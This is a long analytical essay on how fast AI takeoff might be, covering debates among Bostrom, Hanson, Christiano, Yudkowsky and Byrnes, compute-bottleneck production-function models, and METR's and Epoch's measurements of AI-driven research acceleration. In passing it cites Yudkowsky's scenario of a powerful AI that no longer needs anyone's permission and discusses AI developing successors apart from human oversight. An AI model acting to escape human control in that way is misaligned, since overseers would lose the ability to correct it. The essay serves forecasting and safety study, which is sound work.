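Grace challenged Bostrom's late-insight scenario in 2014, when she led an online reading group on his book. She thought it conceivable, but said it seemed rare at a large scale and had no particular connection with intelligence. One could suppose that almost any unfinished project lacks only a final insight. She also pointed out that Bostrom's example of tools and general reasoning explains why people might overlook rapid progress, but not why progress would be rapid.

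Grace also questioned Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could improve quickly by reading the internet once it reached human level. She asked why it would not have done so before reaching that level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet, long before those models could do most human jobs. As her reasoning implied, one expected source of a sudden gain was used up early.

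The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. He expected many people to improve many technologies over decades or centuries. Hanson thought a mind had many separate parts, so no single discovery could improve most of it. He also expected the first humanlike AIs to be computer copies of scanned human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning.

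### How simple general ability is

Byrnes and Hanson disagree most directly about whether general ability has a simple core. A small genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but it still has room for many separate ideas. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the brain might combine twenty innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, and each step usually has to be useful, so an AI with only some of the twenty should already be able to do something.

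Another reader replied that researchers might find the pieces in a different order than evolution did. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked. But someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. So even if the brain evolved gradually, AI researchers copying it could succeed suddenly.

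A simple idea can also take a long time to find. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote in reply to Byrnes that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, although they took many years to develop. Byrnes made a related point in 2025 about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. He argued that although people had failed to prove it for a very long time, the proof might still be simple, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find.

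How quickly people learn is another possible sign of a better algorithm. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers train self-driving systems on billions of miles of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most of this difference disappears in a fair comparison, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. As evidence, it cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by disguising objects and ladders. When they hid all the main visual cues at once, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two.

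In a comment on that article, Byrnes accepted that comparing driving hours alone is unfair, but said that a fair comparison still favors the brain, because no existing general algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading books and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also argued that a lifetime of rich sensory data can't be the main explanation for the brain's advantage, because people who are born deaf and blind are about as intelligent as others, even though by his estimate sight and hearing supply more than 99% of the data that reach the brain.

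The article estimated about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but nobody has run this test. It also predicts that the methods that close the remaining gap will need more computation, while Byrnes expects them to need far less. The brain is good evidence that better learning methods exist, but much weaker evidence that one of them would run on a gaming graphics card.

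### How useful an incomplete version would be

Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose ability, expressed as an IQ score, triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore accept the same smooth growth curve and still disagree about how suddenly its consequences would arrive.

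Part of the dispute was about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. A reader showed that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in predicting text. Gwern, another reader, replied that nobody could have used the trend to predict when useful abilities would appear. Christiano offered to predict gradual change in anything that mattered more, such as revenue or the number of jobs AI could do. Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from having large economic effects until a much stronger AI no longer needed anyone's permission.

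The two views are hard to test because their predictions are almost the same until the end. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement they could bet on, whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it slightly more likely, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favors him only slightly, because their probabilities had not been very far apart. The systems were also language models with further training, rather than the product of a missing method.

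Byrnes adds that a new kind of AI could seem to come from nowhere because language models have raised the standard it has to meet. Suppose its ability rises steadily from 0 to 100 over ten years, with superintelligence at 100. If a score of 20 were enough to be useful, people would have eight years to adapt. But if language models already score 80, hardly anyone would use the new AI until it passed them, and superintelligence would follow two years later.

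Greenblatt replied that developers would combine the new method with language models, which could make it useful much earlier. For instance, a language model might supply the knowledge while the new method learned from experience on the job. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because he expects imitation to get in the way of real understanding. A person who hears something she does not understand asks what it means, while a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat it.

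Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument here. Developers have a strong incentive to find a useful way to combine the new method with language models, even if the obvious ways fail, and they have already combined imitation with reinforcement learning successfully. But if the new method were incompatible with language models, as Byrnes expects, its early versions might have few users.

### Whether investment removes the large gains beforehand

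If thousands of well-funded people are looking for better methods, they should find the big improvements before AI becomes powerful enough for those improvements to be dangerous. Christiano uses this reasoning to explain past surprises such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Few people had invested much in computer Go, so nobody had made the intermediate improvements. He expects far fewer such surprises once companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

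Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with large potential profits. His examples of such delayed breakthroughs include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. No large industry was searching for any of these beforehand, so they are poor precedents for a discovery that AI companies have overlooked. His example of the cortex is better, because decades of research and billions of dollars have not produced an accepted explanation of how it works.

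Evolution also poses a problem for the view that long optimization removes large inefficiencies. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* raised this problem in response to the claim that human brains are already close to efficient. Either animal brains were also close to efficient and that did not prevent the leap to humans, or they were not, and large inefficiencies can survive hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

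Investors are now also funding the search for alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes work on world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change), pure reinforcement learning, and combinations of neural networks with symbolic logic. This funding makes it more likely that someone will find a missing method, if there is one, and less likely that a small, unnoticed group would find it alone and develop it into superintelligence.

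Byrnes and Greenblatt argued in most detail about what would happen after the discovery. Byrnes challenged gradualists to name something that would hold the new AI back for long. Greenblatt answered that the algorithm would be inefficient at first. He expects the first version to need perhaps a thousand times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and to run on a huge cluster of chips. In his view, an AI trained on such a cluster would be able to do a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

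He also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. From DeepMind's published results, he estimated that going from a skilled human player (about 2 standard deviations above the median player) to one far better than any human (about 7.5) took 30 to 300 times more computation. For future AI, he expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held all the way from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations, the improvement would take about 38,000 times more computation.

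| Increase in computation needed | Time at the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|
| 30-fold | 2.4 years |
| 300-fold | 4.0 years |
| 38,000-fold | 7.5 years |

These times apply only if the first version already uses the largest available computers and the algorithm does not improve. Byrnes expects researchers to start with something like ten data-center chips. A 300-fold increase would then require 3,000 chips, which a large AI company already has. Greenblatt's estimates are therefore compatible with a takeoff lasting weeks if Byrnes is right about the hardware, or several years if he is wrong.

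During the exchange, Byrnes asked which improvements had made language models more efficient. He found no good list, so he wrote his own in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he also contrasts two views. One is that machine learning researchers quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing a given thing with the data and hardware they have. The other is that large gains remain and take thousands of person-years to find.

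Byrnes associates the first view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the AI of 2017 within three years if they had modern computers, software and data. That is only 60 person-years of work. Byrnes shares this view but draws the opposite conclusion about takeoff. He argues that if researchers use up the gains from a method quickly, progress is smooth while they keep the same method. But when someone discovers a fundamentally different method, researchers will use up its gains quickly too.

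The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports Byrnes's claim that such gains are cheap. At METR's rough estimate of $2,500 in labor for each 1% improvement, the 31-fold speedup would cost about $860,000, or a few person-years. However, experiments on such a small model are quick, and people working on a new kind of AI would have no comparable collection of published tricks. Byrnes thinks that some 100,000 neuroscience papers could fill that role.

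Readers of Byrnes's article gave him reasons to think he had undercounted the gains. One reader listed over a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Byrnes raised his estimate of the improvement in core algorithms since the Transformer from 3–5x to about 10x. He still thinks the history of language models favors the first view, but not strongly.

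*Foom & Doom 1* argues, in a note added in July 2026, that language models needed a long series of improvements mainly because they depend on so much data and computation, and that a brainlike AI would not need as much. Greenblatt disputes the second claim, at least for early versions of such an AI, so the note is unlikely to persuade anyone who expects those versions to need a large cluster.

### What the success of language models has changed

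Language models support each side on a different point. A single, fairly simple design can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which fits the idea of a simple core better than Hanson's picture of many separate parts. But cruder versions became useful and attracted huge investment before anyone had built a superintelligence. This is what one would expect from Christiano's argument, and it was much less obvious in 2018.

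The positions have also moved closer together. Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* remarked in 2025 that even MIRI seemed to treat larger language models as a possible route to superintelligence. Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. So a person can expect very fast progress without believing in a missing algorithm.

Byrnes thinks the abilities of language models come almost entirely from imitating human text, so he does not treat their success as decisive. He expected this reliance on imitation to keep them near the limits of existing human knowledge. In 2025 he wrote that they could not found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and predicted that they never would. He thought they would remain research aids, like search engines.

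The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 make that last prediction hard to defend. They included a better way to multiply matrices, which experts had sought for fifty years and a search engine would not have found. The discoveries show that language models can go beyond what people already know, at least where a computer can check the answer. They are weaker evidence about whether the models can found companies or carry out other long projects with no clear test of success, and Byrnes could still be right about those.

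Patel had similar doubts in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover the algorithm for general intelligence, which people had sought for most of a century. He has since come to expect rapid progress from many modest improvements combined. That progress would not require AI to find such an algorithm, or even that one exists.

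Gradualists can't use the success of language models to rule out a better method. Greenblatt accepts that a new method could make progress substantially faster. How suddenly progress sped up would depend partly on how similar the method was to present systems. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that general AI will very probably still use neural networks and deep learning. It notes that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, also expects the solution to come from deep learning. Developers could quickly adopt a successor based on deep learning, because they already have suitable chips, software and engineers. They could also combine it with their existing models, which would make the transition smoother.

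People who think language models are not enough need not expect a fast takeoff either. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the researcher Ege Erdil thinks AI needs something beyond scaling, yet he expects slower progress than his colleague Matthew Barnett does, with further obstacles appearing as AI improves. Barnett expects only a few major obstacles and thinks larger models and more training may overcome them fairly soon.

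Language models might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes thought this unlikely in 2025, but said it would not change his main concern, because the dangerous period would still begin after the discovery. A gradualist could describe the same events as one more step in AI's growing contribution to research. Both descriptions would be accurate if AI improved steadily for years, found a far more efficient way to learn, and then improved much faster.

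## What slows AI research when some of its steps become fast

AI systems will probably do much of the work that leads to the next big gain, whether that gain is a new learning method or a long series of small improvements. AI research involves thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments on chips, preparing training data, and interpreting the results. AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others, so the pace of research increasingly depends on the steps that are still slow.

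### Which steps have become fast

Writing code has changed the most. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied their output by about four, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

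AI has also become very good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) found that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

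Models have improved less at choosing what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked models to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

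As Amdahl's law predicts, speeding up some steps has made others the bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two ways better AI can relieve such bottlenecks. A more efficient model does more research on each chip, while a more capable one takes over tasks that previously only people could do. If a few human tasks hold up everything else, running more copies of today's model would help little, but a more capable model could help a lot.

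Neither kind of improvement supplies more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three competing uses for chips: running AI researchers, running their experiments, and training the next model. Most of the debate about limits is about the experiments.

### A formula for labor and experiments

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a "constant elasticity of substitution" production function. For AI research it looks like this:

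Y = (a L^p + (1 − a) K^p)^(1/p)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, L is research labor by people and AI systems, and K is the computing power available for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters relative to experiments. The number p describes how easily one can replace the other. If p is 1, extra labor can fully make up for a shortage of computing power. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a), known as the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more labor always helps but doubling it less than doubles progress. If p is negative, labor and experiments are complements, and a shortage of either holds back progress.

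If we set today's labor and computing power both to 1, then Y is also 1 for any a and p, so Y measures the pace of future progress as a multiple of today's.

Now suppose that p is negative and labor grows without limit while the chips stay the same. L^p then shrinks towards zero. With p = −1, for example, a thousand units of labor give L^p = 0.001. The labor term disappears and leaves a ceiling:

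highest possible Y = (1 − a)^(1/p) × K

With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2K for p = −1 and 32K for p = −0.2. K starts at 1, so even an unlimited number of highly capable AI researchers could speed up progress by at most 2 times in the first case and 32 times in the second.

| Labor, with computing power fixed at 1 | Pace if p = −1 | Pace if p = −0.4 | Pace if p = −0.2 | Pace if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
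| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The four columns are fairly close for a tenfold increase in labor but extremely far apart for a hundred-thousandfold one. The early stages of automation therefore provide little evidence about where progress would stop accelerating.

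The ceiling is just as sensitive to a, which gets much less attention. With p = −0.2, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the ceiling from 32 to about 3, and raising a to 0.8 lifts the ceiling to more than 3,000. Nobody knows a's value well enough to choose among these ceilings.

### The case that chips set the limit

The intuitive argument is that with a fixed stock of chips, progress would eventually slow down however many AI researchers there were. Researchers can't work out on paper which ideas will improve a model, so they have to run experiments, which take chips. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but there is a limit to how many they can save. New ideas also become harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

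Writers at Epoch AI describe this with the production function. Oberfield and Raval's study of American manufacturing found a degree of substitution between labor and capital that corresponds to p = −0.4. The Epoch writers argued that if AI research is similar, progress from software alone would slow to a halt before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers. Computing power and labor are substitutes in their baseline version, so no ceiling exists, but they are complements in a version that accounts for the size of the most advanced models.

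The two versions differ in what counts as an experiment. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips, while the largest models come to need ten times as much compute to train. It can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more than before at the size of the largest models. Its experimental capacity has grown tenfold if researchers can learn what they need from small runs, but not at all if they need runs close to full size. Data from four companies over ten years isn't enough to show which version is right.

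### Why the limit may come late

Tom Davidson gives many replies to the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One concerns economists' estimates of p, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15 and imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the scenario in question multiplies labor by many thousands.

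The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, but AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researcher quality matters a great deal.

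Given time, people also reorganize work around whatever is plentiful. A factory that gets twice as many workers but no new machines gains little in the first year, and more once its managers have redesigned production. So long-run estimates of p are closer to zero. Davidson thinks AI researchers who think very fast could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They might run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or look for improvements that need few experiments.

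Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means to run them. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. K would then grow during a software-driven takeoff even without new data centers.

A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that their number would stay fixed. Davidson points out that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down over that period, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

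The history of language models gives mixed support to that argument. Experiments that used little compute were enough to show the Transformer's value, but Byrnes thinks researchers needed many compute-heavy ones to find the Chinchilla correction. Growing training runs also made existing methods look better every year, which could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than thirtyfold. He therefore expects p to be between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low limit on the speedup, since nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited superintelligent labor. He concludes that limited computing power probably would not block the early stages of a takeoff but could well block later ones. He gives a 10 to 40%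 chance that effective training computation could increase 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

He says the difference between p = −0.2 and p = 0 is unimportant until labor has grown to about 100,000 times today's level. The table suggests that it matters sooner, since at a thousand times today's labor the pace is 10 with p = −0.2 and 32 with p = 0.

### Whether training data runs short

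If better training data produced most of the recent efficiency gains, as Millidge argues, a shortage of that data could slow research even with plenty of chips. Forethought looked for such a bottleneck in 2026 and concluded that data would slow a software-driven takeoff but not stop it from accelerating.

The amount of data seems the least worrying constraint. Researchers can reuse the same text across experiments, and progress in software partly means learning more from the same data.

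Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers' current methods, including practice tasks built from software that people wrote, all rely on skill that people already have. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they have to produce better examples themselves, perhaps by using a lot of computation on each one. This is possible because a problem can be much easier to set and check than to solve, but it is more expensive.

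Forethought calls another obstacle the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If an AI system invented a replacement, the only material about it at first would be the system's own notes. Current models need many varied examples to learn something well, so they might be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. They could write the missing material, but that would take computing power and time.

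Forethought argues that handicaps like these apply equally at every stage, so they delay a takeoff without changing its shape. Suppose three successive improvements in AI would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months instead, and progress still accelerates.

This acceleration depends on the handicap staying constant. If data problems became 50% worse with each improvement, each of the three would take 12 months, and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but nobody has experience yet with producing training data far above human quality. Its best evidence is that developers in many fields are already close to that level, apparently without slowing down.

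Forethought is more worried about data in the period before AI can do all of AI research. AI can learn from plenty of code, but few records show how a good researcher decides which result to trust. Companies may have to create such records for each part of the research process.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that AI systems now help to improve AI. But he expects friction at each step to make progress closer to linear, when it might otherwise have been exponential.

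If each new model makes research 50% faster, research is 7.6 times as fast after five models. If the gain instead halves with each model, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, research never becomes more than about 2.4 times as fast.

One source of friction is that AI agents do best when they have a single number to improve, such as the loss on a test set, while top researchers have to make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He recalls similar excitement about automated machine learning when he was a doctoral student, but says it never changed his job.

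An experiment at Anthropic supports both sides. AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, and the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. That failure resembles the gap Lambert describes between test scores and useful models.

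Running more agents in parallel also has diminishing returns, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. If each agent has a 1% chance of thinking of a certain improvement, a hundred agents have a 63% chance of finding it and a thousand are almost certain to, so the next nine thousand add almost nothing. If the model would never have an idea, running more copies won't produce it. People also limit the gain as long as they assign the work. Lambert thinks many researchers can direct three or four agents, but few could come up with 300 useful tasks a day.

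The last source of friction is organizational. Companies may let agents spend less than a million dollars a day on small optimizations, but executives decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lambert thinks this slows improvement only slightly. He gives it more weight as a reason to doubt that AI systems would develop their successors in isolation from people.

His argument about human supervision is strongest for systems like those of early 2026. Models can learn to divide up work, and a better model may have ideas that a weaker one never would. The argument about narrow goals seems likely to hold for longer, because models are easiest to train on tasks with checkable answers.

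### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether friction has so far outweighed the gains from faster steps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, chips and staffing. They estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

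Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

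*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Outsiders can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

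Doubling the speed of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, whose growth did not speed up. If they supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress, software has to advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Labor is only one input to software progress. With equal weights and p = 0, a 2.5-fold speedup takes 2.5 squared, or about six times, as much labor. Because easy discoveries also run out faster, Cotra guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Staff put it at about twelvefold in informal reports.

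Putting these figures back into the production function shows which values of p they allow. With a = 0.5 and no extra chips, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much labor if p = 0, 8 times if p = −0.2, and 11 times if p = −0.4. If p = −1, no amount of labor is enough. A tenfold speedup of labor is therefore compatible with the estimate from manufacturing, under which progress could never become more than 5.7 times as fast. Even p = −1 is possible if labor was the scarcer input to begin with, since with a = 0.8, four times as much labor would be enough.

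Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation. He thinks the result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not a limit that takes hold somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

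Anthropic's supply of chips also grew during the measurement. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that pays for serving customers, but Anthropic's computing power is still growing rapidly, so its record can't show what would happen without such growth.

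Some of the acceleration METR attributes to AI may come from these chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Quadrupling both inputs makes progress four times as fast, while quadrupling labor alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. After accounting for the extra chips, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's statement about training computation doesn't address his argument, which is about experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its chips, and a series of such snapshots would help to determine how much of the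 acceleration comes from extra chips.

### Epoch AI's tests of real work

In the same month, Epoch AI published results that look much less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

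METR measured how quickly models were improving, and Epoch measured how good they were. Models can improve faster than before and still do poorly. METR's figure comes from tasks with clear answers and applies to a company where people still choose the goals and decide which results to believe. Epoch asked models to do whole pieces of work, including the judgments that Anthropic's researchers make themselves. A model that picks out the wrong findings can still make an expert much faster, as long as the expert reads the results.

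One of Epoch's findings is a reason for caution about METR's estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have roughly equal scores on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable. METR's published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of that index. If models with equal scores can differ this much on real tasks, scores rising twice as fast as before need not mean that models are becoming useful researchers twice as fast. METR says it saw stronger evidence that Anthropic redacted, so its conclusion may be better supported than the public part of its report suggests.

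### Which limits an algorithm could remove

Poor research judgment seems fixable with a better algorithm. Models judge results badly at least partly because they have few examples to learn from, yet people learn to do it from far fewer. A more efficient way of learning would help and would also remove most of the paradigm tax. Byrnes expects this kind of discovery, but existing methods might also gradually improve judgment. Anthropic's models improved from 51% to 64% in five months at spotting a better next step where a researcher had gone wrong.

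The need for large experiments is partly an algorithmic problem too. If someone found a reliable way to predict, from a run a thousand times smaller, whether an idea would help a full-size model, a company could test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips, as if K had grown from 1 to 1,000. Under the formula, in the pessimistic case of p = −1, multiplying either labor or the number of experiments by a thousand roughly doubles the pace of research, while multiplying both by a thousand makes research a thousand times as fast.

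So a discovery of this kind would have little effect while human labor is scarce but an enormous one once AI labor is plentiful. It comes closer to the commenter's late, decisive sub-problem than anything in the history of matrix multiplication. But developers have for years used cruder versions, forecasting the results of large runs from small ones. A perfect version may also be impossible. Some improvements may not show up in small models, so no analysis of small runs could detect them.

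Other limits are physical. Building data centers and supplying them with power takes time, and so does the final training run, even if every decision before it is instant. A more efficient algorithm can reduce the hardware a given model needs, but it doesn't increase the supply of hardware.

Code review, the allocation of chips and the approval of large projects are organizational limits. AI can take over some of the reviewing, and Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. How much of the rest AI can take over depends on how much authority people are willing to give up. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that training runs cost so much that companies eventually have to pay for them with revenue, which depends on how fast customers, regulators and courts adapt. Investors can fund the runs for a while, so the need for revenue would probably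 constrain a takeoff lasting several years much more than one lasting several months.

Today's evidence doesn't point to one sub-problem that holds back all of AI research. An algorithm might remove some of the limits but not others. For example, a company that solved the problem of judgment would still have to wait for experiments and approvals. A sudden thousandfold acceleration is therefore unlikely in the near term, but research could still become several times faster under most of the values of p in the table.

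## From one efficiency jump to the speed of takeoff

Suppose someone finds an algorithm that makes AI software a hundred times more efficient. Developers could then run a hundred times as many AI researchers on the chips they already own. But after such a large gain, the easiest improvements might be gone. Whether later progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### A growth model for AI software

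Economists describe this contest with a short equation:

g = c × R^u × A^(−b)

A is software efficiency, or how much AI ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. R is research effort, g is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant. The exponent u measures how strongly the growth rate responds to research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With u = 0.5, four times as much effort makes progress only twice as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With b = 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves half as fast for the same effort.

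The returns to software research, r, equal u/b. One can estimate r from a field's history without knowing u and b separately. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, and efficiency grew at a steady rate throughout, r is 1.5.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises with efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Replacing R with A gives:

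g = c × A^(u − b)

If r is above 1, u is larger than b and growth accelerates as software improves, which is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

Yudkowsky discussed a similar quantity in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking a mind can do if it spends its thinking on improving itself. Suppose r is 0.8 and a company doubles the number of chips that run its AI researchers. The extra research eventually adds 0.8 doublings of efficiency, the research made possible by that gain adds another 0.64, and so on. The total approaches four doublings, or a 16-fold gain. If r is 1.2, each round adds more than the one before and the total has no limit.

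Yudkowsky argued that evolution is evidence of good returns. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, which suggests that each increase was worth the extra energy it used. But a bigger brain is more hardware, so this is weaker evidence about what better algorithms can do on a fixed stock of chips.

### What a hundredfold jump changes

The immediate effect of a hundredfold efficiency gain is a head start of about 4.4 years, since the gain equals 6.6 doublings and Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of eight months.

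If AI does the research, a k-fold efficiency jump multiplies the later growth rate by k^(u−b). With u = 0.5 and b = 0.4, r is 1.25, and a hundredfold jump makes later growth about 1.6 times as fast. With b = 0.6, r is 0.83, and later growth is only 0.63 times as fast. The jump doesn't change r in either case. It brings forward an explosion that was already under way if r is above 1, and adds one large step to a process that is slowing down if r is below 1.

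These figures depend above all on the assumption that a lucky jump makes later ideas as hard to find as ordinary progress of the same size would have, which could easily be wrong. The new algorithm might open up an unexplored field with as many easy improvements as the old one had before the jump. In that case only the research effort would change, and growth would be 100^0.5, or ten, times as fast. This comes close to the permanent cut in recalcitrance that the commenter's scenario requires. Or the new algorithm might be near the theoretical limit, leaving little to find.

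| Who does the research | Effect of the jump on later ideas | Growth rate after a 100-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with r = 1.25 | As hard to find as after ordinary progress | 1.6 times as fast |
| AI, with r = 0.83 | As hard to find as after ordinary progress | 0.63 times as fast |
| AI, with u = 0.5 | No harder to find than before | 10 times as fast |
| People, with b = 0.4 | As hard to find as after ordinary progress | 0.16 times as fast |

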